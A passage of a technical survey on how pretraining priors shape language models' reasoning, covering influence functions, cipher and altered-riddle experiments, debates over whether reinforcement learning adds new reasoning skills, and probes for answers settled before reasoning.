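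This fits the worry that a model may treat its own arguments as fresh evidence. However, a separate language model estimated the beliefs from the text, which could bias the slope. If models word their opening view cautiously and their conclusion firmly, the slope will be positive even when the underlying probability has not changed. Random errors in scoring the opening view would make the slope look too low.

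### Predicting behaviour and computing Bayes' rule

A model can fail an exact test and still make predictions very close to a Bayesian's. Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, argue that the useful measure is how much the departures cost in predictive accuracy. They measure this in bits, where perfectly predicting a fair coin flip would save one bit compared with guessing. After 256 observations of a two-valued sequence, Qwen2.5-7B's predictions cost only 0.020 bits more per observation than exact Bayesian ones. For Qwen2.5-14B the excess was 0.011 bits. (Both figures include a small adjustment that keeps any probability from reaching zero.)

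The order of the examples accounts for part of the remaining gap. A Bayesian learns nothing about a coin from the order of its flips, but a transformer also processes information about each token's position. When Chlon and colleagues reset the position numbers within each example, the effect of reordering on Qwen2.5-7B's predictions fell by a factor of about 21. Small transformers they trained without position information gave the same prediction for every order. But removing this information badly hurt accuracy on a task where the first example had a special meaning, so it is not a general fix.

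We cannot tell how a network produces its predictions from how close they are to Bayesian ones. Chlon and colleagues compared the Qwen models with a simple non-Bayesian method that uses the frequencies observed so far as its predictions. With few observations, the models were much closer to the Bayesian predictions than to the simple method's. But the simple method is a weak comparison at that stage because it gives zero probability to any outcome that has not yet occurred. Adding one to every count fixes this, and the models were about as close to the add-one method as to the study's Bayesian standard. The add-one method is equivalent to Bayesian inference with a particular prior, so these results cannot distinguish a network that represents a prior from one that has learned a good way to smooth counts.

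Chlon and colleagues found that a probe could read the running counts from the activations of Qwen2.5-7B almost perfectly. They then copied the part of the activations that represented the counts in one sequence into the model's processing of another. At two of the model's later layers, this produced more than 85% of the difference between the two sequences' predictions, while random changes of the same size had almost no effect. The network therefore uses the counts, but this narrows the possibilities only a little, because any sensible method of predicting the next symbol would use them too.

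The belief equation's S-shaped curves can help someone judge how many misleading examples a prompt could contain before a model's behaviour changes sharply, whatever the network is computing. But the model's stated 70% is a considered degree of belief only if it doesn't depend on the order of the examples or move predictably as the model rereads what it already has. Tests so far have sometimes found both problems.

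## Traces of the training data in a model's reasoning

Researchers cannot directly inspect a real model's prior, but they can look for the effects of particular kinds of training text on its answers.

### Tracing an output back to documents

The most direct way to measure what a document contributed to an output is to remove the document from the training data, retrain the model and see how the output's probability changes. Researchers can do this with small models, and they pretrain some of these on controlled mixtures of data to study later reinforcement learning. For a large model, testing a single document would take as much compute as the original training run.

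Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. If one document counted slightly more in training, the finished weights would shift a little, and the shift would make a given output slightly more or less likely. The estimate is:

influence ≈ −∇log P(output | prompt)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(document)

L is the model's prediction error on the document. ∇ denotes a gradient, which lists how fast a quantity changes as each weight changes. H describes how the total training error curves around the final weights, and multiplying by its inverse accounts for the effect of all the other documents on the weights. The score is high when adjusting the weights to predict the document better would also make the output more likely. A score of 1 means the document raised the natural logarithm of the output's probability by 1, which multiplies the probability by about 2.7. For a model with seven billion weights,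 H would have about 5 × 10^19 entries, so researchers must approximate it.

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) used this method in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* to test whether models reason by retrieving solutions from their training data. They studied two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion weights, and scored five million documents (about 2.5 billion tokens) sampled from across pretraining. Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as how tall the highest mountain is, and 40 simple mathematical ones, such as (7 − 4) × 7 or the slope of a line through two points.

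The researchers then searched the 500 most influential documents for each question for its answer. They found it for 55% of the factual questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger, compared with 7.4% and 0% of the mathematical questions. The sample did contain many of the intermediate results, including steps from 13 of the 20 arithmetic problems, but in lower-ranked documents. The top-ranked documents often showed how to do the calculation. Code or a formula for finding a slope appeared in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model, and for all 20 with the larger one.

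A document that helped with one slope question also tended to help with the others, even though the numbers were different. Most factual questions had no such overlap. Most control questions, which looked like the mathematical ones but required no reasoning, had none either, so similar wording can explain only part of the pattern. Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models had learned procedures they could apply to new numbers.

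The sample covers only a small part of the pretraining data, and the missing documents might include worked solutions with a large influence. Ruis and colleagues think this is unlikely for sums with small numbers, especially because the answers to many steps were in the sample and had little influence. They also leave fine-tuning out of their influence scores and treat the network's attention layers as fixed. They chose types of problem that the models solved at least 80% of the time, so the study concerns reasoning that usually succeeds. A model that has learned a general procedure can still apply it to the wrong problem.

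### Likely answers and common tasks

If training to predict text shapes everything a model does, the probability of a piece of text should affect accuracy even on tasks where that probability is irrelevant. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) tested this prediction on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Their main example is a shift cipher called rot-13, which replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, so that "Stay here!" becomes "Fgnl urer!" Decoding means moving every letter back 13 places, whatever the message says.

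GPT-4 correctly decoded 51% of messages that were ordinary sentences from news stories. It decoded only 13% when researchers replaced some of the words with unlikely ones and shuffled the order. When they asked it to reverse a list of words, its accuracy was 97% if the result was a likely sentence and 53% if it was unlikely.

McCoy and colleagues explain the effect with Bayes' rule, where the prior is an output's probability as ordinary text and the evidence is the input. Only one message fits a cipher, so a perfect decoder would give every other message a probability of zero and the prior would not matter. An imperfect decoder leaves some probability on wrong messages. Suppose, for illustration, that the true message fits the cipher 20 times better than a rival, but the rival is 100 times more probable as a sentence. The decoder would then favor the rival by five to one. In one such error,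 GPT-4 decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet", which is fluent English but a poor match for the letters.

The frequency of the task also affected performance. Rot-13 is common in online forums, where people use it to hide spoilers. Both models decoded it much better than rot-2, which is no harder but about 60 times rarer in internet text.

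These experiments asked for an answer without step-by-step reasoning. A year later, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of them with o1-preview, an early OpenAI model trained to write a long reasoning trace. Its accuracy on shift ciphers ranged from 92% for the most likely messages to 47% for the least likely. The penalty for rare tasks had shrunk much further. For example, o1-preview formed acronyms from the second letters of words almost as accurately as from the first letters (99.9% against 100%), though it used far more reasoning tokens. The penalty returned on harder versions of the tasks, such as sorting a list of words that all began with the letter i, where o1-preview was clearly better at alphabetical order than at reverse order.

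The extra tokens suggest that o1-preview partly made up for an unfavourable prior by reasoning longer. But the trace is also generated text, and McCoy and colleagues point out that the same bias towards likely wording could therefore enter at each step.

### Rare tasks and newer models

Evidence on later reasoning models is less direct. *CipherBank* (2025) tested chat and reasoning models on nine ciphers and found that they generally did better when the hidden text had a recognisable structure. It attributes this to models fitting decoded fragments to plausible language instead of following the cipher's rule. That agrees with the earlier results, although structured text may also be easier to decode for other reasons.

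*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) varied how common the task was by asking five models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to solve 80 programming problems in familiar languages and in five that almost nobody uses. One of these, Whitespace, consists entirely of spaces, tabs and line breaks. The best models solved every problem in Python and JavaScript. In the rare languages, no model solved more than about 11%, even with the language's documentation in the prompt and several rounds of error messages. Three worked examples raised accuracy by less than one percentage point on average.

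Rarity is only one possible cause, because the inventors of these languages made them awkward on purpose. A human expert in Python would struggle with them too. Rarity is also hard to measure. Sharma and Chopra counted labelled projects on the code-sharing site GitHub and found the language Brainfuck to be about 340 times rarer than Python. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (2026) counted files in a collection of public code and put the ratio at about 100,000.

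That paper also reports a way around the problem through metaprogramming, which means writing a program that produces or manipulates other programs. An agent with tools can use it to do some of the work in a language it knows well. Even if a model has low accuracy when writing directly in a rare language, the same kind of model may still be able to do the task as an agent.

### Famous problems with a changed condition

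Altered versions of famous problems test the prior more sharply, because the familiar answer is now wrong. In one old riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday. The answer is that his horse is named Friday. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) changed the second Friday to Monday, which removes the trick, and made similar changes to 29 other riddles. They gave both versions to nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

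The models answered 84.9% of the genuine riddles correctly, but 50.7% of the altered ones. In 90.8% of the errors on altered riddles, the model had looked for a trick where a literal answer was enough. A hundred human participants, by contrast, answered 50.5% of the genuine riddles and 80.5% of the altered ones correctly. All nine models ran with extended reasoning switched off and had to give one answer with a one-sentence explanation. The results therefore describe the models' first inclinations, which a reasoning trace might correct.

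Models trained to reason at length can make the same kind of mistake. In *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) altered 84 competition math problems and wrote 80 variants of well-known puzzles. In one, the rabbits of the Fibonacci problem are permanently infertile, so their number never changes. A reasoning model treated "permanently" as "temporarily" and produced the usual Fibonacci sequence.

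Jang and colleagues also compared each paragraph of a reasoning trace with a solution to the original problem and a solution to the altered one, and measured the share of paragraphs closer to the original solution. Accuracy hardly fell until this share passed about 40%, so a model could spend some time on the old solution and still recover. In traces that ended in a wrong answer, the share rose as the reasoning went on, although a model may also commit to a method in its first few words.

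Smaller models have trouble with changed rules as well as changed puzzles. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) gave reinforcement-trained models problems whose premises contradicted known facts. Accuracy fell from 74.8% to 41.2% for a model with seven billion weights, and from 64.2% to 36.0% for one with three billion. The paper concludes that the models were reciting what they had memorised, but accuracy could also have fallen because unfamiliar rules are harder to apply.

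### Memory, misreading or a reasonable repair

A model that gives the original answer to an altered problem may be recalling the original. It may also have missed the change, or noticed it and assumed it was a typo. Each explanation calls for a different remedy, and we can't tell which one applies from an accuracy score.

One control is to check whether a model's wrong answers would have been right under the original rules. *MatheMagic* (2025) changed the rules of arithmetic, showed models examples of the new rules and counted how often their answers fit the ordinary ones. Qwen2.5 models often reverted to ordinary arithmetic. The 32-billion-weight version adapted partly as the number of examples grew, but smaller versions kept reverting even with many examples.

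*MemoReason* (2026) found much less of this with facts. It gave four models documents that kept familiar names but changed the numbers and dates, then asked questions that depended on the changed values. On reasoning questions, the original fact accounted for only 1.95% to 3.22% of wrong answers, averaged over questions. The average counts a question that a model never got wrong as zero, which understates the rate. Even so, most failures must have had some other cause. Ordinary arithmetic appears in training far more often than any single date, so its prior may be harder to override with a few lines of text.

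Fascendini and colleagues tested for memory more directly by giving each model the first 40% of a riddle and asking it to continue word for word. Some models reproduced as many as 43% of the riddles almost exactly. When a model had memorised a riddle, it was more likely to solve the original version and less likely to solve the altered one. This is good evidence that memory of the particular riddle plays a part, beyond a general habit of treating anything riddle-like as a trick. But the test doesn't rule out that the model took the change for a typo and answered the original riddle, since that also requires knowing the original.

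To identify misreading, Jang and colleagues had another language model check whether the first 15 paragraphs of a trace took account of the changed condition. They then calculated accuracy for those traces alone. These are the results on altered problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, for a standard chat model and a related model trained to reason at length:

| | Took account of the condition | Correct overall | Correct when it took account of the condition |
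|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 76% | 46% | 59% |
| QwQ-32B | 82% | 42% | 49% |

The reasoning model registered the condition at least as often but used it less, so misreading can't explain most of its errors. The comparison between the two models is less certain because it is based on 34 problems, and the accuracy figures have margins of error of about seven points either way. A second set of 50 problems showed a similar-sized gap in the same direction.

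The most charitable explanation is repair, where the model treats a changed riddle as a mistake and answers the original. Suppose that, of every 1,000 people who type out a famous riddle, five garble a condition by accident and one changes it deliberately. A model that answered the original riddle would give five of those six people what they wanted. Benchmarks contain only deliberate changes, so the same policy would score zero on them. Fascendini and colleagues consider a similar defence, that the training data make it rational to look for a trick in a riddle. They reply that the models still failed to check whether the content called for a trick.

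Their human results are little help here, because they excluded trials in which the participant already knew the riddle, and someone who has never heard a riddle has no reason to suspect a typo in it. The demand for a single definitive answer also left the models little room to query the wording. But a riddle in which a cowboy arrives on Friday and leaves on Monday after three days makes sense as written, with no error to correct. Jang and colleagues report an even less defensible case, in which a puzzle included a statement that it was not a Tower of Hanoi problem (a well-known puzzle about moving discs between pegs). The model took that statement for a typo and solved the Tower of Hanoi.

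Another control comes from *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026), which disguised famous probability paradoxes by changing their wording but not their mathematical structure. Models were almost perfect on most of the originals, but their scores fell by more than 20% on average on the disguised versions. Correcting a supposed typo can't explain this drop, because the right method was unchanged. Several models also recommended switching choices in a problem that looked like a classic where switching is right, but had been altered so that switching was wrong.

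### Text questions in late 2026

More recent models make far fewer mistakes of this kind. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, including altered riddles and questions with false premises. The questions come in groups of four close variants, and the researchers kept only those that at least one earlier model had got wrong. The five best models, among them GPT-6.2 Astra and two versions of Gemini 4, answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try.

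The researchers also used a stricter measure, the chance that a model answers all four variants correctly on four tries each. On groups of text-only questions, the nine best models scored between 83% and 97%. A single mistake in 16 attempts fails a group, so even a score of 83% implies that individual errors are rare.

Across all 18 models, about 8% of wrong answers, or less than 1% of all attempts, solved the familiar version of a question or accepted a false premise. The figure is approximate because another language model classified the errors. It also understates the risk on altered riddles, since most of the questions tested something else. Nearly three-quarters of the errors came from misperceiving images. People can make similar mistakes. One question left out of the final set was about an event that never happened, and three of the four people who tried it named a real treaty.

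On the mathematical and rule-following text questions, Gemini 4 Carbon's score on the strict measure rose from 55.1% at low reasoning effort to 97.5% at high effort. Kelly and colleagues did not report how much of that gain came from altered problems. On those problems, a longer trace gives a model more chances to detect the change, but also to produce reasons for dismissing it.

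## Does reinforcement learning add new reasoning or make old reasoning likelier?

Pretraining leaves habits that still show in a model's answers, so it matters how much later training can change. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards greatly raises scores in mathematics and programming. It might do this by teaching the model new ways to reason, or by making it use the best of its existing ways more often. In the second case, the prior from pretraining would also limit what the finished model can solve.

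### What the reward can reach

Each solution that the model samples in training earns a reward of 1 if it passes an automatic check and 0 if it fails. A widely used method called GRPO compares the rewards within a group of solutions to the same problem, often eight or 16:

advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes solutions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If one solution in eight passes, its advantage is about 2.6 and each failure gets about −0.4. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, call this a zero-advantage group. When each try has a 1% chance of success, a group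 of eight contains at least one success only about 8% of the time, so the model learns least from the hardest problems.

The starting probabilities also affect how fast the model learns. In a simple version of reinforcement learning, the average upward push on a problem-solving method is its current probability times the gap between its success rate and the model's overall success rate. In the invented example of a sound and a familiar method, the sound one started at 20% and was right 90% of the time, while the model was right 42% of the time overall. The push is 0.2 × (0.9 − 0.42), or about 0.1. If the sound method had started at 0.1%, the push would have been about 160 times weaker. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* calls such effects rich-get-richer dynamics.

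Rewarding a success on one problem might still help the model with another that it has never solved, because each update changes weights that the model uses for every problem. Much of the dispute is about how far that help extends.

### Counting what a model can solve

To find out whether a trained model can solve more problems than its base model, researchers usually compare their pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled solutions is correct. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, then:

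pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model solves a problem in 1% of its attempts, its pass@k on that problem is 1% at k = 1, about 63% at k = 100 and about 92% at k = 256. A benchmark score averages pass@k over all the problems. Researchers estimate pass@k for each problem by drawing n solutions, counting the c correct ones and computing the chance that a random k of the n would include at least one correct solution.

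Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@k at large k. Suppose a base model has a 1% success rate on each of 100 problems, and training raises the rate to 50% on 80 of them but lowers it to zero on the other 20. Pass@1 rises from 1% to 40%, while pass@256 falls from 92% to 80%. The trained model is far more useful to someone who asks once, but it can no longer solve 20 of the problems.

### The case for reweighting

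Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. They compared Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 models of 7 to 32 billion weights with versions that other groups had trained by reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with one try, but the base models caught up and then overtook them when each model had tens or hundreds of tries. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, the largest base model led its trained version by about nine percentage points with 128 tries.

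The researchers also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves and tested it on 821 competition-style problems that they had kept out of training:

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the gain at pass@1 came in the first 150 steps, while pass@256 barely changed. Coverage fell mainly with longer training. Pass@256 ranged from 67.0% to 69.7% across six training algorithms, so some matched or slightly exceeded the base model. The evidence that training adds little at large k is therefore stronger than the evidence that it always reduces coverage.

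On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME competition, a model trained with reinforcement learning solved 19 at least once, and its base model solved those 19 and four more. Yue and colleagues also measured the probability that the base model assigned, token by token, to the trained model's solutions. It was about as high as for the likelier of the base model's own solutions, though this test covered only two problems. A model trained instead to imitate solutions from the stronger DeepSeek-R1 solved more problems than its base at every number of attempts k, which suggests that training on another model's text can extend the range of problems a model can solve where training on its own samples does not.

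Sorting traces by method, as in the invented example, gives a more direct test. In *On the Mechanism of Reasoning Pattern Selection in Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Li and Zou (2025) did this for arithmetic puzzles and difficult mathematics problems. They measured how often a model used each reasoning pattern before and after training. Then they gave it the beginning of a solution in each pattern and measured how often it finished correctly. Training made the models use the more successful patterns more often, but sometimes hardly changed the success rate of each pattern.

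Researchers who control the pretraining data can look for the source of those patterns. Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) did this in *Echo Chamber*, using several training algorithms and model sizes. Reinforcement learning tended to concentrate each model's output on patterns from pretraining, and changing the mix of pretraining data changed which patterns it amplified.

*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) discusses a related result by Gandhi and colleagues (2025), who identified four habits associated with successful reinforcement learning: checking results, backtracking from a failed approach, setting intermediate goals and working backwards from the target. Models that initially lacked these habits improved less under the same training, and further pretraining on text rich in them made later gains much larger. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning depends on the model it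 starts from, but weaker evidence that it teaches nothing new, since a habit such as backtracking could help a model discover solutions it had never produced.

### Are the extra solutions lucky guesses?

With a large k, a model can also get problems right by guessing. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random 1,024 times would have about a 64% chance of getting any given problem right at least once. The base model that solved 23 of the 30 problems scored 77%. A base model's output is also more varied than a trained model's, which could make it more likely to hit the right number by accident.

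Yue and colleagues read the models' reasoning to check whether correct answers came from valid solutions. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, they examined the problems that each model solved at least once but in fewer than 5% of its tries. The base model had produced at least one valid solution to 24 of its 25 such problems, and the trained model to 23 of its 25. For AIME, they first removed problems that the base model occasionally got right when it answered without reasoning. The curves for the remaining 18 problems kept a similar shape. Among the hardest of these, the base model had a valid solution to five of six problems, not counting one unclear case, and the trained model to four of six.

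They found the same pattern in programming, where a guess would almost never pass the required unit tests. To test whether the base model led because its output was more varied, they made the trained model's output equally varied by sampling less likely tokens more often. This helped the trained model a little, but the base model stayed ahead at large k. Lucky guesses are therefore unlikely to explain the whole pattern, although too few competition problems were checked by hand to show how much guessing contributes.

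The opposite mistake is to assume a model can't solve a problem because none of its samples did. Cai and colleagues calculate that 256 straight failures show, with 95% confidence, only that the success rate is below about 1.2%. A language model gives at least a tiny probability to nearly any text, so strictly speaking, training almost never creates a solution the model had no chance of producing before, and whether a solution counts as new depends on how many tries are allowed.

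### The case for new skills

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that ordinary pretraining data is so vast and uncontrolled that it is hard to tell whether a behaviour came from pretraining or from reinforcement learning. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by inventing skills that the model could not have seen. They wrote 25 functions that change a string of letters and gave them meaningless names such as func_16. One function removes repeated neighbouring letters, turning "tihess" into "tihes". Another reverses the string, so applying both to "tihess" gives "sehit".

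The experiment had two stages. First, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct learned each function separately by training on its own correct solutions, with the function's definition removed from the prompt. In the second stage, the researchers trained copies of this model in different ways and tested them on combinations of functions that the second stage had not used:

| Second stage | Two functions | Three functions |
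|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | under 25% | near 0% |
| Imitating its own correct solutions to pairs | 15% | under 3% |
| Reinforcement learning on pairs | 64% | 27% |

The model trained on pairs also improved on chains of four functions, from about 1% to 15%. On chains of five, its lead over the first-stage model grew from four percentage points with one try to about 25 with 1,024 tries. If reinforcement learning only made old reasoning likelier, the lead should shrink with more tries. It did shrink on single functions and pairs, which the first-stage model could already solve with enough tries. Yuan and colleagues suggest that this kind of learning doesn't show up on benchmarks full of problems that a base model can already solve with enough tries.

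The skill also carried over to Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. With three numbers, accuracy rose from about 17% to 35% after reinforcement learning on strings alone. The model improved only if it had already learned the basic skills for Countdown, and it failed completely without them.

These results could also mean that reinforcement learning removed a recent bad habit, rather than teaching the model to combine functions for the first time. Before the second stage, the model's most common error on three-function problems was to ignore the combination altogether. It had just finished training on more than 100,000 single-function examples, which may have taught it to apply one function and stop. The transfer to Countdown fits either explanation.

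Other experiments suggest that the training problems have to include combinations of skills. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that models trained on two mathematical skills separately usually mastered each one but failed when a problem needed both. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that practice on separate skills did not reliably prepare models for combined tasks, although practice on combined tasks also helped with the separate skills. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning helped a model progress from two-part problems to longer chains only if earlier fine-tuning had included some two-part examples. Without those examples, training on longer chains gave no improvement, even though the model had every separate skill.

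Reinforcement learning can produce large gains on new combinations of skills when those combinations are within the model's reach. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied solutions to Countdown puzzles as trees of smaller calculations. They found that trained models could solve puzzles with more numbers, and with tree shapes, that were absent from training. The models learned shallow, balanced trees before deep, lopsided ones. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* used an artificial language in which researchers could check every step, and reports that the trained model solved problems the pretrained one rarely solved even with far more tries. According to *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a small Qwen3 model went from almost no correct programs to 60–70% on some unseen combinations of skills, such as simulating a rotating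 box that also moves. But it stayed near zero on problems with qualitatively different behaviour, such as special repeating paths.

### Starting earlier, or with a teacher

If reinforcement learning amplifies what pretraining supplies, its effect should depend on how much pretraining comes first. Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, trained a one-billion-parameter model from scratch on 50 billion tokens and applied reinforcement learning to versions saved along the way. After four billion tokens of pretraining, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 on GSM8K from about 2% to 18%. By ten billion, reinforcement learning alone matched the usual sequence of supervised fine-tuning on example solutions followed by reinforcement learning.

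Reinforcement learning raised both pass@1 and pass@32 when applied directly to a saved version of the model. It raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32 when applied after supervised fine-tuning on the same questions. Bansal and colleagues conclude that the narrowing others had blamed on reinforcement learning comes largely from the fine-tuning before it.

That explanation does not fit Yue's mathematics results, because those models had also gone straight from base model to reinforcement learning. The two studies also differed in how many tries they allowed. Bansal and colleagues stopped at 32, while many of Yue's base models took the lead only with more. Bansal's headline results also leave out some training runs on the earliest saved versions that failed to improve. The experiment shows that direct reinforcement learning can widen the range of problems a small, lightly trained model can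 solve in a moderate number of tries, but it did not test whether the base model would catch up after a thousand.

Cai and colleagues tried to widen the range of problems a model can solve at larger k. They sampled 256 solutions to each training problem to find the problems the model rarely or never solved. In each round, a teacher model wrote solutions to between 20 and 43 of these problems. The model then learned to imitate these solutions before reinforcement learning on a wider set of problems. After three rounds, average pass@256 across five models and three mathematics benchmarks was 9.8 percentage points higher than for the starting models, whereas after ordinary reinforcement learning it was 0.5 points lower.

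The base models left 538 problems unsolved, counting each model separately. The trained models solved 226 of these but failed on 38 that the base models had solved, leaving 350 unsolved.

The teacher makes this a weak test of what reinforcement learning can add by itself. Yue and colleagues had already found that solutions from a stronger model can extend the range of problems a student can solve, and Cai and colleagues did not test a student that received only the teacher's solutions. The starting scores Cai and colleagues report are also strangely low. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a model built for long reasoning, solved 15.2% of a standard set of math problems on the first try, while the older Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 49.8%. If the test setup lowered some models' scores, part of the gain could come from learning to work within that setup. Two of the paper's tables also disagree on some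 single-try scores, though this matters less for the claim about pass@256.

### Whole solutions and their parts

Qu argues that whether reinforcement learning creates new abilities has no general answer, because it depends on what the starting model can do. Qu proposes two measurements. Full-solution support is how often the model produces a complete correct solution within a practical number of tries. Primitive coverage is how reliably it carries out each step when told which step to do and given the intermediate result. Since one missing skill can block a solution, Qu scores coverage by the least reliable step.

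These measurements give three regimes:

- In the amplification regime, the model knows the steps and sometimes produces whole solutions. Reinforcement learning should make those solutions more frequent, with large gains at pass@1 and small ones at large k.
- In the composition-limited regime, it knows the steps but almost never puts them together. Reinforcement learning can help if an occasional success earns a reward. Otherwise the model first needs examples of combined steps or easier problems.
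- In the acquisition-limited regime, it lacks some of the steps and needs to learn them by other training.

A model that solves whole problems but fails on the steps they supposedly require has probably used another method, memorised the answers or been given a badly designed test.

Qu tested the idea on Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma-3-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds three to the first digit, keeping only the last digit of the sum. Applying F and then G to 47120 gives 71204 and then 01204. Each test problem asked for two to four operations, including both kinds. The models received different lessons beforehand, then the same reinforcement learning. These are the results for Qwen3-1.7B:

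| Lessons before reinforcement learning | Accuracy on F alone / G alone | pass@1, before → after | pass@64, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 100% / 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F and G separately | 100% / 100% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F and G, plus 100 mixed sequences | 100% / 100% | 6% → 45% | 18% → 48% |
| F and G, plus 300 mixed sequences | 100% / 100% | 75% → 99% | 89% → 100% |
| F only, plus 300 mixed sequences | 97% / 0% | 0.3% → 17% | 3% → 38% |

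Qwen3 and Qwen2.5 could perform both operations perfectly, but this did not help them until they were given some examples that combined the two. Gemma, however, went from solving no test problems to solving 48% at pass@1 without any mixed examples. Qu found in the training logs that Gemma had solved six of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 tries before reinforcement learning began. Those few successes were apparently enough to start the improvement.

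### How much of the dispute remains

Qu's distinction explains a good deal. Yuan's first-stage model could already solve pairs of functions given enough tries, so reinforcement learning had successes to reward. Training made those successes common, and the ability then extended to longer chains that the model had rarely or never solved. Both sides are partly right in such a case. Reinforcement learning rewarded only solutions the model already sampled, but the trained model could solve problems that had been out of practical reach. *Select and Improve* also fits, if its model never produced a whole solution until fine-tuning had shown it some.

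The proposal also helps explain Bansal's comparison, because supervised fine-tuning had already raised pass@32 and left reinforcement learning less to add. But amplification predicts small gains at large k, whereas Yue and colleagues measured losses after longer training. Qu's two measurements describe the model before training and do not show which solutions it will lose during training. That loss may be related to how traces begin.

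The second measurement is also less useful than it looks. In the last row of the table, Qwen3 scored zero on G alone, which should mean it lacks a necessary skill. Yet it used G correctly inside some sequences and improved with reinforcement learning. The other two models showed the same pattern. Qu acknowledges that the experiments do not show that testing the parts predicts anything beyond what full-solution support already does. Without the second measurement, the finding is mainly that a model needs occasional successes to learn from, which follows from the advantage formula.

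It is still unclear how far learning spreads from problems a model sometimes solves to problems it never solves. The artificial tasks show that it can spread to longer chains and new combinations of known skills, but *RL Grokking Recipe* found almost no spread to problems that need a different kind of solution. Most of these experiments used models with fewer than ten billion weights, and the largest model had 32 billion. The experiments do not show where the limit lies for leading systems, whose reinforcement learning may be longer and more varied.

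### Preparing a model for reinforcement learning

If reinforcement learning depends so much on its starting point, developers can try to improve that point. Qu treats midtraining, the stage after general pretraining, as preparation for reinforcement learning. Developers would then use it to supply missing skills and at least a few whole solutions, even if this did not produce the highest score straight away.

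Bansal and colleagues offer some support for this. Their model with one billion weights gained relatively little from reinforcement learning on MATH, a set of competition problems. When they pretrained a new copy with ten billion extra tokens rich in mathematics and reasoning, the gain became much larger. Making the model four times bigger raised its scores both before and after reinforcement learning, but barely changed the gain. They spread the extra data throughout pretraining instead of adding it in a separate stage, so the result is more about the data's content than its timing.

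An ordinary accuracy score can be a poor guide to whether a model is ready for reinforcement learning. Cen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Behavior Injection*, note that some models improve greatly under this training while others stall or get worse. One condition they name for improvement is that the model's sampled solutions succeed at a useful rate. Qu cites Kang and colleagues (2025), who found that models with higher scores after supervised fine-tuning sometimes ended up worse after reinforcement learning, and that pass@k at large k predicted the final performance much better.

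## Is the answer settled before the first word of reasoning?

Training makes some answers more likely than others, but a likely answer may still depend on the reasoning that comes before it. If a model has settled on an answer before it starts reasoning, researchers should be able to read that answer from the activations at that point, and to change it by altering those activations. The model should also give the same answer when it skips the reasoning. Each of these predictions has held on some tasks and failed on others.

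### Reading the answer from the activations

Cox and colleagues tested five small instruction-tuned models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families on four kinds of yes-or-no question. The models judged whether a sentence contained an anachronism, whether an action was socially acceptable, whether a sentence about sport was plausible and whether a statement followed from a few premises. The prompt listed "yes" and "no" as options A and B in random order, so a preference for one letter could not help the probe.

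The researchers used 500 questions to build each probe and another 500 to test it. The probe is the average of the activations before a "yes" minus the average before a "no", and a new question's score is the cosine of the angle between the probe and that question's activations. They measured how well the scores predicted the answers with the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen question the model went on to answer "yes" has a higher score than a randomly chosen one it answered "no". Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

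| Task | AUC, lowest to highest of five models | Average accuracy without reasoning | Average accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.99–1.00 | 78% | 80% |
| Social acceptability | 0.99–1.00 | 86% | 86% |
| Sports | 0.81–0.96 | 72% | 82% |
| Logical deduction | 0.69–0.88 | 69% | 78% |

Cox and colleagues treat logical deduction as the exception to early answering mainly because of these scores. They also note that reasoning improved accuracy most on that task.

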